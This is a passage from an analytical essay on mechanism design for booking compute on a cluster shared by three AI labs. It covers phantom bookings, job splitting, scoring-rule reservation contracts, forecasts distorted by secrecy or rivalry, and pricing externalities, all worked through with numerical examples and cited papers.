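| Number of chips | Too low, and the run can't start; too high, and the price and risk can only rise |
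| Cost of delay | Can get the lab a start date it likes less |
| Total value | Usually nothing, unless the run is barely worth its price |
| Odds of each duration | Nothing until they cross a break-even point |
| List of possible arrival times | A missing date can cost the lab its slot; an extra date costs nothing |
| Odds of each arrival time | Nothing |

A consequence of the second-to-last row is that a cautious lab will list every week of the year, since an unlisted week may leave its run without a start time. The provider then learns the size of the run and how much the lab minds waiting, but much less about which month the run will be ready, which is the main thing it wanted the lab to forecast.

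### Phantom jobs

A phantom job is the extreme case of this weakness, because the true probability that the run will ever be ready is zero. Its owner loses nothing by booking it, but the scheduler counts it like any other job.

Suppose Lab A books a phantom run of 50,000 chips for 12 weeks from March on an empty cluster, and states that it will certainly be ready. Half the cluster now appears to be full. The price of a chip for one of those weeks rises by a factor of

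(4 × 100 × 12)^(50,000/100,000) = √4,800 ≈ 69

Lab B's quote for 40,000 chips for ten weeks rises from $1.3 million to $92 million. Lab B may still buy if its run is worth $200 million, but a run worth $80 million would be priced out and the chips would stand idle. The proof assumes that a single job can at most double the price, but the job behind this increase doubles it six times.

Prices never fall, so Lab B's quote for those weeks would stay at $92 million even if Lab A admitted in February that no run was coming. Lab A's phantom run also distorts the announced risks. Once Lab B has booked its 40,000 chips, every simulation for Lab C shows a load of 120,000 chips and an eviction. The scheduler then steers Lab C away from March, even though Lab B's and Lab C's runs together would need only 70,000 chips.

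A lab that wants the cluster to itself can go further by first booking its real run of 50,000 chips, at the low price and with the highest priority, and then booking a phantom run of 45,000. A single week now costs 131 per chip, more than any job is worth, so nobody else can buy. The lab still pays the low price for its real run, because that price was fixed on the day it booked.

None of this contradicts the truthfulness theorem, because Babaioff and colleagues assume that customers are myopic and consider each job separately. A phantom on its own gives its owner zero gain, the same as submitting nothing. It also doesn't protect the owner's real run, which later bookings could never have evicted. The owner's reason for submitting it must lie outside the mechanism, such as slowing down a rival.

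Placeholder bookings are a related problem, more innocent and probably more common. Suppose Lab A has no firm plans in January but books 50,000 chips for 12 weeks just in case. That locks in a price of $2 million and a place ahead of everyone who books later. If it waits until Lab B has booked, the same slot costs about $50 million. An honest forecast would give the run a low probability, but the lab's own price and priority are the same whether it reports 10% or 100%. Every lab that might conceivably need the cluster therefore has an incentive to book it early.

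People do the same with much cheaper equipment. *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2016) describes biology equipment that cost as much as $3 million a year to run and that four research groups shared on a first-come, first-served basis. The booking sheet was always full, but a technician who went to look often found nobody using the machine. Free reservations and uncertain schedules were enough to cause this, without any ill will between the groups.

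### Splitting, merging and false names

A lab can also describe one real run as several jobs, but under the 2022 price rule each booking raises the price of the next. If Lab A books its 50,000 chips as one job on an empty cluster, it pays 0.5 per chip for 12 weeks. If it books them as two halves, the second half costs 4.2 per chip.

The same feature also rewards the opposite trick, in which two labs pose as one customer. If Lab C books eight weeks just after Lab B has taken 40,000 chips, it pays about $24 million. If the two labs instead submit a single 70,000-chip job lasting ten weeks, Lab C's share is $1 million. Such savings would be trivial with thousands of small jobs, but with three large ones they give the labs good reason to coordinate, and the provider then gets a forecast of a combined run that neither lab plans.

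Splitting a run into two jobs can still be worth the higher price because it protects part of the run from eviction. In the earlier case, Labs A and B each have an even chance of needing chips in March. If both do, Lab C's run loses all 30,000 chips when booked as a single job, even though 10,000 would have been free. If Lab C instead books 10,000 chips first and 20,000 afterwards, the smaller job survives whichever labs need chips, but the two jobs cost $69 million in total, compared with $36 million for one. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how useful a third of the chips would be to Lab C. Splitting also means that no single statement shows the full size of the run, which matters to a regulator who looks at jobs one by one.

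Different rules probably couldn't remove the temptations to split and merge jobs without giving something up. Moulin (2008), in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness*, studied users who share a server and want to wait as little as possible, and proved that users can manipulate every deterministic rule for ordering their jobs by splitting them, merging them, or both. A lottery avoids the problem if users care only about their average wait. Moulin's version draws the job to be served last, with odds proportional to size, and then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs, but few labs would plan a $400 million run around a lottery. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that even with payments, no system of cash transfers prevents both manipulations on a server that takes the shortest jobs first.

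If a lab can open accounts under other names, the provider may not know that the jobs belong together. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves scheme, a second name can reduce the lab's bill. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example with two goods, which could be the two halves of a cluster. One bidder values each half at 7 and both together at 14. A rival offers 12 for both and has no use for one. Under a single name, the first bidder wins both and pays 12, the value the rival loses. Under two names, each name pays the rival's 12 minus the other name's 7, which is 5, for a total of 10. Yokoo and colleagues also prove that no auction of this kind can be immune to false names and always give the goods to those who value them most.

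That trick fails against the 2022 mechanism because its posted prices only rise, so a second name can never make the first name's slot cheaper. This is an advantage of posted prices over auctions that compute payments from all the bids.

A fake bid that its owner abandons is closer to a phantom job. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe an auction of two items in which one bidder offers $100 for the pair and another offers $40 for item A. A third bidder values item B at $20 and would normally win nothing. She bids $100 for A under one false name and $60 for B under another, and both names win. The name that won B owes nothing, so she gets B for free and ignores messages to the name that won A. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies auctions that resist this stronger form of cheating. In the 2022 mechanism, an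 abandoned booking doesn't lower its owner's price, but it is easier to make because the owner isn't charged for it.

False names are less of a worry among AI labs than on an auction website, because only a handful of companies can plausibly ask for 30,000 chips and a provider would want to know who they are before agreeing. A subsidiary or a reseller could still act as a front. A cloud provider could also book fake jobs on its own cluster to raise prices, and labs would have trouble telling because they see the prices but not the bookings behind them. *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (2025) notes that people usually associate fake bids with sellers, and cites an estimate that 22% of listings in a sample of eBay's car auctions contained them.

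### Evictions that cost less than the model assumes

Modern training runs have to survive frequent interruptions, so an eviction is far from the total loss assumed in the 2022 model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that hardware on this scale fails about every 18 minutes. Developers resume runs from saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints.

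Training runs can now save checkpoints frequently with little slowdown. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) saved one after every training step and slowed training by less than 0.9%. A three-month job on 9,600 chips was making progress up to 97% of the time. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a smaller run on a cluster of 504 chips, where 23 abnormal stops lost an average of 0.98 hours of training each. For Lab A, an hour would be about 0.05% of its 12-week run. Most of the time lost to an eviction would come from waiting for new chips.

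Some systems already routinely handle losing chips to another user. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one at WeChat that tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services need their chips back, and can resume training on a different number of chips. *GFS* (2025) presents a scheduler that evicts low-priority jobs to make room for urgent ones and relies on the evicted jobs' checkpoints so that they don't have to start over.

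A run may not have to stop when the cluster is overloaded. Ordinary large-scale training halts every chip when one fails. At 100,000 chips, according to Salpekar and colleagues, restarting takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, leaving only 44% of the time for training. They raised that share to 80% by dividing the run into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model, so that a chip failure stops only its own group. A provider could use the same flexibility if all three labs wanted to train at once. Lab C could give back 20,000 chips and continue more slowly on its other 10,000.

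This would make overbooking far less harmful, but the theorem still wouldn't apply. If every run consisted of separate groups of 5,000 chips, the cluster would be 20 times the size of the largest piece, still far short of 470 times. More importantly, the proof requires many jobs whose delays are largely independent, and all ten groups of Lab A's run would become ready on the same day.

Checkpoints also create a new reason to lie. An evicted lab pays nothing for the weeks it used and keeps a partly trained model, which the scheduler values at zero. Suppose Lab C faces the same choice again, with independent delays, so the announced 25% risk is correct, and a September start is worth $165 million. The scheduler compares $153 million for March with $164 million for September and chooses September. If the checkpoint left after an eviction is worth $80 million to Lab C, March is worth 153 + 0.25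 × 80 = $173 million. Lab C can therefore gain $9 million by exaggerating the cost of delay, even though the risk estimates are correct.

If a rule charges only for finished jobs, a lab could save its model on the last day of a run, stop the run and owe nothing. The formal model excludes this by assuming that a job ends only when it finishes or the scheduler removes it. A real provider would have to bill for the time used. The launch plan would then also have to account for the value of an unfinished run, which only the lab knows.

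### Fees, deposits and track records

The obvious remedy for phantom jobs is to charge for no-shows, as gyms and restaurants already do. *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (2019) mentions a cycling studio that charges $20 for a missed class. The right amount is hard to choose because, as Ma and colleagues observe, a small fee has no effect and a large one drives people away.

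Their solution is to let participants bid the penalty they would accept. The highest bidder gets the slot, and owes the second-highest bid only if it doesn't use it. Suppose a run is worth w to a lab, which will be able to go ahead with probability p. The lab breaks even at the penalty z for which p × w = (1 − p) × z, so it should bid

z = w × p ÷ (1 − p)

For a $400 million run, a lab with a 50% chance of going ahead bids $400 million, a lab with a 10% chance bids $44 million, and a lab with a phantom run bids nothing. The bid therefore contains information about reliability that the 2022 mechanism never extracts, but it also depends on the run's value. A lab that is 90% sure would bid $3.6 billion, which nobody could expect to collect. Ma and colleagues therefore also analyse a version with a maximum penalty, in which labs willing to accept the maximum compete by bidding a payment they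 make whether or not the run goes ahead.

Penalties on this cluster are also limited by what it costs a lab to use the chips it booked. Lab A's phantom booking of 50,000 chips for 12 weeks costs $2 million if the lab actually uses it. If the no-show fee were $20 million, Lab A could run a meaningless job for 12 weeks and pay the $2 million instead. The provider would see busy chips and a forecast that had apparently come true. A fee works only if the price of chips also makes pointless use expensive, and the 2022 rule sets very low prices on an empty cluster.

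Compensating evicted customers, which would seem a fair counterpart to a no-show fee, can itself attract phantom bookings. *Online Ad Slotting With Cancellations* (2008) analyses a market in which a publisher can cancel advertising slots sold in advance if it pays the advertiser compensation. Some participants may book slots only in the hope of being compensated. The mechanism keeps its main properties despite these speculators, and the paper leaves limiting their role further to later work. On the three-lab cluster, a speculator would make large phantom bookings for weeks when an eviction was likely.

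A provider could also rely less on what labs report and more on the prediction engine that Babaioff and colleagues suggest. If Lab A had abandoned four of its last five bookings, the engine might count a new booking of 50,000 chips as 10,000. A phantom booking would then raise Lab B's quote by a factor of 2.3 instead of 69, but a genuine one would leave the cluster badly overbooked. A lab with a poor record would also have a reason to come back under another name. Babaioff and colleagues acknowledge the subtler problem that the customer's beliefs, the engine's predictions and the true odds are three different things.

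The most direct fix would be to pay labs for accurate forecasts using a proper scoring rule, which sets the payment after the event and pays the most on average when the forecast probability is honest. Lab A would then have a reason to report 50% if it believed the chance was 50%. Ma and colleagues considered such rules for their own problem and doubted that they would help, partly because the forecaster also decides whether the forecast comes true. A lab that would lose money if its 90% forecast of a March start proved wrong may start in March even if the run isn't ready.

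## Reservation contracts that charge for inaccurate probabilities

A provider can build a scoring rule into the price of the chips, as Wu, Zhang and Huberman did in *Truth-telling Reservations*, a 2005 paper from HP Labs. The customer states the probability q that it will need a block of capacity. Later it pays f(q) if it uses the capacity and g(q) if it doesn't. With the right pair of prices, its expected bill is lowest only when q is its honest estimate. The contract therefore gives the customer a strict incentive to report this estimate honestly, which the 2022 scheduler doesn't do for arrival times.

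In the basic model, a unit of capacity costs 1 in advance and C at short notice, where C is more than 1. A customer that needs the unit with probability p would normally buy ahead if Cp is above 1 and otherwise wait. If C is 5 and p is 10%, waiting is the better plan, but the customer pays five times the advance price whenever it does need the unit. Wu and colleagues add a coordinator, who collects a probability from every customer and buys the expected number of units needed in advance (500 units for 1,000 customers who each say 50%). The coordinator serves everyone who needs a unit and buys any missing units at the late price. A cloud provider could be the coordinator.

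### Deriving the two prices

A customer whose true probability is p, and who states q, expects to pay

p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q)

For this to be lowest at q = p, its slope there has to be zero:

p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0

For example, if the customer has a 90% chance of using its reservation, raising q slightly from 90% has to add $9 to the bill for non-use for every $1 it takes off the bill for use. The customer is nine times as likely to get the discount as the surcharge, so it gains nothing by changing q.

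Many pairs of prices meet this condition. Wu and colleagues choose the simple slopes f′(q) = −k(1 − q) and g′(q) = kq, where k is a constant that the coordinator sets. They also require that a customer who is certain to need the unit pays the advance price, and that one who is certain not to need it pays nothing. That gives

f(q) = 1 + k/2 − kq + kq²/2

g(q) = kq²/2

The paper doesn't state what a wrong report costs, but the formulas give it in two steps. The expected payment works out at p(1 + k/2) − kpq + kq²/2. Subtracting the same expression with q = p leaves

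cost of misreporting = (k/2) × (q − p)²

in multiples of the advance price. The cost depends only on the size of the error, so overstating a probability by 20 points is exactly as expensive as understating it by 20.

The constant k has two upper limits. If k is above 2, some customers would pay less for using the unit than for leaving it unused, so they would claim it even when they didn't need it. If k is above 2(C − 1), customers who are unlikely to need the unit would do better to ignore the contract and buy late. Wu and colleagues also give 1 as a minimum for k, though none of their conditions seems to require it.

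### A $100 million reservation

Suppose a block of chips for a training run costs $100 million in advance and $200 million at short notice. C is then 2, and k can take its highest value of 2.

| Stated probability | Bill if the run goes ahead | Bill if it doesn't | Expected bill if honest | Cheapest plan without the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $181 million | $1 million | $19 million | $20 million |
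| 50% | $125 million | $25 million | $75 million | $100 million |
| 70% | $109 million | $49 million | $91 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $101 million | $81 million | $99 million | $100 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

If a lab is 90% likely to train but states 0% to hide the run, it pays $200 million nine times out of ten. Its average payment is $180 million, which is $81 million more than if it had stated 90%. A lab that books a phantom run and states 90% pays $81 million, whereas a phantom booking on the three-lab cluster cost nothing.

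Small lies cost the lab much less. If it reports 70% instead of its true 90%, it loses only $4 million on average, and an error of five points costs $250,000. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it changes little near the true probability. It would deter a lab from inventing or concealing a run, but a lab would hardly notice the cost of a slightly inaccurate forecast.

The contract saves the most for customers who are least sure whether they will need their reservation. A lab with a 50% chance of needing it saves $25 million on average, while a lab with a 90% chance saves just $1 million. Wu and colleagues also compared a seller's earnings from the contract with its earnings from ordinary advance and late prices, assuming customers' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. When every customer's chance of needing the unit was below 20%, the contract earned 0.141 per customer,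 compared with 0.087 from ordinary prices. When the chances were all above 80%, both methods earned 0.250. A provider whose main customers are labs with nearly settled plans would therefore have to value the forecasts themselves to prefer the contract.

### Paying for the option first

The lab owes at least g(q) whether or not it takes the chips, so the coordinator can collect that amount on the day of booking. The contract then becomes an option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy something later at a fixed price. A lab that states 90% pays $81 million now and another $20 million if it takes the chips, while a lab that states 10% pays $1 million now and another $180 million if it takes them.

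Wu and colleagues suggest that customers could choose an option from a price list instead of stating a probability, and the coordinator would infer the probability from their choice. The early payment also helps with phantom bookings, because the provider already holds the money when the run fails to appear and doesn't have to collect a penalty from a subsidiary.

### Uncertain sizes and dates

A customer that doesn't know how much capacity it will need can buy several options for the same day. For example, a lab that will certainly use 30,000 chips and has a 40% chance of needing 20,000 more reserves the 30,000 outright and buys a 40% option on the other 20,000.

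The same contract works when a user is unsure of the date. Wu and colleagues imagine a biochemist who will need a supercomputer for one day next month but has no idea which. He buys 30 options, one for each day, each at a probability of 1/30. With k = 2, his expected cost is 2 − 1/30, just under twice the advance price.

For a lab choosing among slots that don't overlap, the expected bill on the $100 million reservation depends on how spread out its honest forecast is:

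| Forecast | Expected bill |
|---|---|
| March for certain | $100 million |
| 90% March, 10% June | $118 million |
| Even odds of March or June | $150 million |
| Six equally likely slots | $183 million |

The 2022 mechanism lets a cautious lab list every week of the year for free. Under a reservation contract that charges for inaccurate probabilities, a lab that knows its run will start in March but spreads its forecast evenly over 52 separate slots pays about $198 million, almost double what it would pay for an honest forecast.

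The possible dates for a long run overlap, so the lab would buy an option for each day. The 60-day run in the earlier example is equally likely to be ready on 1 March or six weeks later, so the lab would buy 50% options for 84 days and firm reservations for the 18 days in between, which the run would use with either start date. If reserving 60 days in advance costs $100 million, the lab pays $135 million on average, compared with $170 million for a fixed reservation of all 102 days.

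### Updating the forecast

A lab usually learns more as the date approaches, and the provider wants to hear about it. In the three-period version, the customer gives one probability at the start and can replace it later. Its final bill is a weighted average of the bills for the two forecasts:

(1 − αC) × f(q₁) + αC × f(q₂)

if it uses the capacity, and the same with g if it doesn't. The coordinator chooses α between 0 and 1/C. A larger α would let customers book heavily at the low early price and in effect sell the bookings back at the higher later one. Within those limits, Wu and colleagues prove that a customer does best to give its true probability both times.

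Say αC is one half, and in January a lab puts its chance of training at 50%. In February it will learn whether its data is ready, which will change the chance to 90% or 10%. Its expected bill is $75 million if it doesn't update its forecast and $67 million if it does. If the news is bad and the lab leaves its forecast at 50%, it loses $8 million on average.

The drawback is that the two forecasts share one penalty. With the weight split in half, a false forecast in either January or February costs the lab only half of what it would in the simple contract. With more periods, each later update counts for less. In one workable scheme, the second forecast has a weight of one half, the third a quarter and the fourth an eighth. The lab therefore has the weakest reason to report its latest news accurately, even though that news is usually the most useful for planning.

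### The contract as a scoring rule

Brier proposed the same quadratic penalty for weather forecasts in 1950. It is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the spread of such rules in the 1970s through meteorology, economics and psychology. For several possible outcomes, Brier's penalty is the sum of (x − q)² across outcomes, where x is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. With k = 2 and one option per slot, the lab's total bill is the advance price multiplied by (1 + this penalty).

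*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version of a theorem by McCarthy and Savage that shows how to construct every such rule. On a graph with the true probability running from 0 to 1 along the bottom, an honest customer's expected bill is a curve that must bend downwards, like the top of a hill. A customer who states q commits to the straight line that touches the curve at q. The line's height is g(q) at the left edge and f(q) at the right edge. The line lies above the curve everywhere except at q, and the gap is the amount that misreporting adds to the expected bill.

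A provider could therefore punish some errors more than others by starting with a different curve. A logarithmic rule, for instance, imposes an infinite fine on a lab that states a 0% chance of a run that then happens. This would discourage hidden runs, but the provider could not collect an infinite fine. If the provider wants stating q when the true probability is p to cost as much as stating p when the true probability is q, the cost must be quadratic, as Savage showed in 1971.

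A lab can also make its own forecast come true, but the classic theory of scoring rules excludes this possibility. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the event.

Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of being ready for its flagship run. If it isn't ready, it could use the chips for smaller experiments worth $60 million. If the lab states 50%, using the chips costs another $100 million on the day, so the experiments aren't worth running, and its expected bill is $75 million. If it states 100%, it pays $100 million whether or not it uses the chips, so it runs the experiments whenever the flagship run isn't ready. They are worth $30 million on average, which reduces its expected net cost to $70 million. The lab therefore states 100%,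 and the forecast is accurate because the lab always uses the chips. That is enough for a provider planning its capacity, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know about the flagship run, which still has only a 50% chance of happening.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In this example both 50% and 100% are fixed points. The paper proves that forecasters who can influence the outcome generally don't maximise their score by reporting a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecaster's influence is limited. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes, and a lab choosing among start months has many possible outcomes.

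Ma and colleagues also note that, in the similar problem they study, the provider sees whether the customer used the resource but never learns what the use was worth, so it can't score a forecast of that value.

### Simulated clouds and real wind farms

Rogers and Cliff, in *The Effects of Market Demand on Truthfulness*, simulated the HP contract with 1,000 customers, a late price of twice the advance price and k = 1.5. Each customer multiplied its true probability by an "honesty" level between 0 and 1 and reported the result. Occasionally, one customer tried a new honesty level and kept it if its costs fell. The simulation also made chips scarce or plentiful for all customers at once, and customers exercised more of their options when chips were scarce.

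When chips were scarce, the coordinator often lost money no matter how honest the customers were, because too many of them wanted chips at the same time. When chips were plentiful, the coordinator could earn most from customers who understated their needs. In the most extreme case, its profit peaked at an average honesty of 0.64, because fully honest customers led it to buy chips that nobody collected. Rogers and Cliff propose a transaction fee that the coordinator raises when it expects high demand. Their *Forecasting Demand for Cloud Computing Resources* presents a similar two-period model to help providers decide when to invest in new infrastructure.

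Electricity suppliers have the same forecasting problem, because they buy power a day ahead and pay a penalty for any imbalance. *A Scoring Rule-Based Mechanism for Aggregate Demand Prediction in the Smart Grid* (Rose, Rogers and Gerding, 2012) simulates a supplier that shares the savings from better forecasts with the households that provide them. Each household's payment depends on its own score and on the savings from the other households' forecasts, so it can't increase the savings it shares in by lying, and honesty is strictly best for it whatever the others do.

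Households in this model pay to make forecasts, just as a lab would have to spend engineers' time on them. When the supplier passed on less than about 42% of the savings, no household made a forecast. At best, the mechanism achieved 77% of the total benefit that full cooperation among households would have produced. These simulations involved at most ten households, though the supplier's risk per household fell as their number grew. *Mechanism design for information aggregation within the smart grid* (Rose, 2013) also let households manipulate how volatile their consumption was. The scoring mechanism still left the supplier better off than no mechanism, whereas sharing the savings equally left it worse off.

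Robu, Kota and colleagues designed scoring-rule payments for groups of small electricity producers and evaluated them on 16 commercial wind farms in the UK. The payments encouraged the farms to band together and outperformed the best existing scheme. The result is encouraging, but wind farms are much closer than AI labs to McCarthy's ideal forecaster, because the weather largely determines their output.

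### Too few labs to share the risk

The coordinator profits because customers' needs average out. If 1,000 independent customers each have an even chance of needing a $100 million block, the coordinator buys 500 blocks in advance and earns nearly $24 million per customer after covering occasional shortfalls.

With three such customers, the coordinator collects $225 million on average and spends $225 million, so it only breaks even. It loses $75 million if all three labs turn up or if none does. If their plans depend on the same event, such as the arrival of a new chip, the labs will always turn up together or not at all. The coordinator then loses $75 million on average however many blocks it buys in advance, even if all three labs honestly report their 50% odds.

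The model also assumes that the coordinator can always buy more capacity at the late price, but a full cluster may have none left. *Ensuring Trust in One Time Exchanges*, by Huberman, Wu and Zhang, addresses this with a companion contract in which the provider also states the chance of delivery and pays compensation if it fails to deliver. Customers get capacity in the order in which they booked. If a cluster has room for two runs and the first two labs each have a 50% chance of needing their place, the third lab has a 75% chance of being served, so the provider quotes it a price for a 75% reservation. The misreporting penalty has the same quadratic form for both sides, so a provider also loses by overstating the chance of delivery. But each quote relies on the forecasts of labs earlier in the queue, and Huberman and colleagues warn that estimation errors can accumulate down the queue.

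Honest reporting also depends on labs caring only about their average bill. A lab whose honest forecast is 50% will pay either $125 million or $25 million if it reports that figure. If it reports 70%, it will pay either $109 million or $49 million. This raises its average bill by $4 million but narrows the gap between the two possible bills from $100 million to $60 million, which a lab with a tight budget might well prefer. The provider would then receive systematically inflated forecasts from labs that did not intend to deceive it.

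### Buying late or somewhere else

The contract's force comes largely from the price of buying late, because k can't exceed 2(C − 1). As the late price falls, so do the penalties on a $100 million reservation:

| Late price | Highest k | Hiding a 90% likely run | Shading 90% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2 | $81 million | $4 million |
| $150 million | 1 | $40.5 million | $2 million |
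| $120 million | 0.4 | $16.2 million | $0.8 million |
| $110 million | 0.2 | $8.1 million | $0.4 million |

A better scoring rule would do little to deter labs from hiding runs. With a late price of $110 million, a lab that signs nothing and is 90% likely to train expects to pay $99 million. A lab that honestly reports the same probability must pay at least $90 million on average for the provider to cover its costs. Hiding the run therefore raises the lab's expected payment by at most $9 million under any scoring rule. Phantom bookings are easier to deter, because the provider can demand most of the price up front, as take-or-pay contracts do.

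That deterrent disappears if a lab can sublet its chips. A lab with a phantom booking at 90% has paid $81 million and can take the chips for another $20 million. If it sublets them for $100 million, it loses only $1 million, and it may make a profit if chips have become scarce. The provider would have to forbid resale, or at least find out who is using the chips.

The relevant late price is the lowest one the lab can get anywhere. The lab might have an agreement with a second provider, or its own data centres where it can postpone less urgent work. A block of 50,000 chips is presumably hard to find at short notice, but a large lab may be able to free one internally. If the provider sets k = 2 because its own late price is $200 million, and the lab can get equivalent chips elsewhere for $110 million, then giving an honest forecast and giving none both cost the lab $99 million on average. If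 the other chips cost less than $110 million, the lab saves money by not giving a forecast.

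## When a false report is worth more than it costs

A scoring rule makes honesty a lab's best choice only if the lab's report affects nothing but its bill. A lab with an outside stake in what it reports may therefore distort its forecast, even if it can't buy chips anywhere else.

Labs have at least three such stakes, and each rewards a different kind of false report. A lab that wants to keep its plans secret gains by making a run look unlikely. A lab that wants to delay a rival gains by making its own run look certain, because every chip it appears to need makes the remaining chips scarcer or more expensive. A lab that wants to avoid regulation cares mostly about a single threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, and has little reason to misreport a run far from it.

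### How far a stake moves the forecast

Secrecy is the easiest to put into the reservation contract from HP Labs. Let R be the advance price of the chips, p the true probability that the lab will use them and q the probability it states. Suppose stating 100% costs the lab s more outside the contract than stating 0%, and the cost rises evenly in between. Misreporting adds (k/2) × R × (q − p)² to its average bill, so the lab wants to minimise

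(k/2) × R × (q − p)² + s × q

Setting the slope to zero gives kR(q − p) + s = 0, and therefore

q = p − s/(kR)

If s is $50 million, k is 2 and R is $100 million, the shift is 0.25. A lab that is 90% sure its run will happen states 65%, which raises its average bill by $6.25 million but saves it $12.5 million outside the contract. Any lab with a true probability of 25% or less states zero. If a lab wants to deter a rival, s has the opposite sign and the lab raises its forecast by the same amount.

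The provider can do little about this by adjusting the contract. Wu and colleagues cap k at 2, and at that cap only a more expensive reservation reduces the shift (to about 6 points for a $400 million block). If the lab can get chips at short notice for $110 million instead of $200 million, k can't exceed 0.2. The formula then gives a shift of 250 points, so every lab states zero.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of formula for AI agents that get more freedom when they report higher confidence. It also proves that a strictly proper scoring rule stops being strictly proper when the payoff includes any other term that varies with the report, even a small one.

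A regulatory threshold works differently, because a lab's forecast either reaches it or doesn't. Suppose a duty applies to any lab that puts the chance of a very large run at 50% or more. Under the contract above, stating just under 50% costs a lab $16 million on average if its true probability is 90%, but only $1 million if it is 60%. Labs whose true probability is just above the threshold therefore need the least incentive to misreport, and a regulator would see a suspicious number of forecasts at 49%.

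If the provider knew the lab's stake, it could cancel that stake with a payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park. The forecaster is related to the owner of the indoor venue and would like to predict rain. Boutilier's solution is a payment that, added to what the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, makes a proper scoring rule. The lab would similarly get a refund of $500,000 for each percentage point it states, or $45 million for an honest 90%. The provider could recover the money by charging every customer a flat $50 million more, though some labs would then go elsewhere.

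Boutilier also shows that if the stake is only partly known, the payment can limit misreporting but can't ensure honesty. If the provider refunds $50 million and the true stake is anywhere from $20 million to $80 million, the forecast can still be wrong by 15 points either way. The provider can't correct this by adding 25 points to every forecast, because a stated 65% might come from a secretive lab whose true forecast is 90% or from an honest lab with nothing to hide. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011) found a similar problem in prediction markets, where participants can't establish trust if an outside incentive is uncertain and large enough.

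Track records would expose the shading, but slowly. By a formula in Lovén and colleagues' proof, 96 forecasts are enough to detect a 25-point bias with a 5% chance of error in either direction. A test designed to distinguish 65% from 90% would need roughly 26. At four big runs a year, collecting that many from one lab would still take more than six years.

### Prices that reveal bookings

Keeping the forecasts confidential would seem to remove the secrecy stake. In the 2022 mechanism it doesn't, because anyone can work backwards from the announced prices to the bookings. Let p now stand for the price of a chip for one week. Solving the price rule for y/C, the booked share of the cluster, gives

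y/C = ln(2 × D_m × p) ÷ ln(4 × H × D_m)

On the three-lab cluster, a chip costs $3.33 a week when nobody has booked. Suppose Lab C sees that the price has jumped to $231 a week for 12 weeks from March. In the units of the price rule that is 2.89, and the formula gives ln(69.3) ÷ ln(4,800) = 0.5, which means that 50,000 chips have been booked for those 12 weeks. The scheduler's small reserve makes this estimate off by about 1% when ε is 0.1. Lab C didn't make the booking, so it knows that one of the other two labs did.

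The announced eviction risks reveal more about rivals' plans than the price does. The price depends only on the expected load, so it is the same whether a lab is certain to run a 25,000-chip job or has an even chance of running a 50,000-chip one. But the scheduler also announces a risk for every job size. If Labs A and B have booked 50,000 and 40,000 chips and each has an even chance of being ready in March, the scheduler announces no risk for a job of 10,000 chips and a 25% risk for a job of 10,001. Lab C can then infer a 25% chance that its rivals will need exactly 90,000 chips.

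The total would reveal almost nothing about any one customer among thousands, but with only three customers, Lab A has a good reason to hide its booking and can easily do so under this mechanism. If Lab A is certain to be ready in March but reports a 1% chance, the March price rises by about 4% instead of 69-fold, and Lab A still gets the same slot and pays the same price. The HP Labs contract doesn't reveal bookings this way, because its two prices depend only on the customer's own forecast.

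### Buyers who care what rivals get

In the 2022 model, a lab whose job never runs gets zero value, regardless of which other labs' jobs run. But a lab racing a competitor is worse off when the competitor gets the chips. Economists call this an allocative externality, and *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) shows how a seller can exploit it.

Their opening case is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that another country would buy them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle its arsenal rather than sell it, and in return the United States gave it $900 million in 1994 in economic aid, dismantling money and an extra grant. Russia was thought to have cancelled debts of about the same size.

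The same logic applies to two labs that want the only free block of chips on a cluster:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its own run | $400 million | $200 million |
| Loss if the other lab gets the chips | $300 million | $250 million |

Lab A would pay up to $700 million, since winning gains it $400 million and spares it a loss of $300 million. Lab B would pay up to $450 million. In a second-price auction, Lab A wins and pays $450 million, so it loses $50 million instead of $300 million. The seller can earn more by committing to sell to Lab B if Lab A refuses its terms, and then charging Lab A almost $700 million.

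Now suppose Lab A's run would cost Lab B $450 million. Either run would then leave the two labs worse off in total. The seller would earn the most by leaving the chips idle and charging Lab A $300 million and Lab B $450 million for doing so. The total is $750 million, compared with $700 million from selling to Lab A. A cloud provider could hardly charge for this openly, and the plan relies on threats that the seller would have to carry out if a lab refused to pay.

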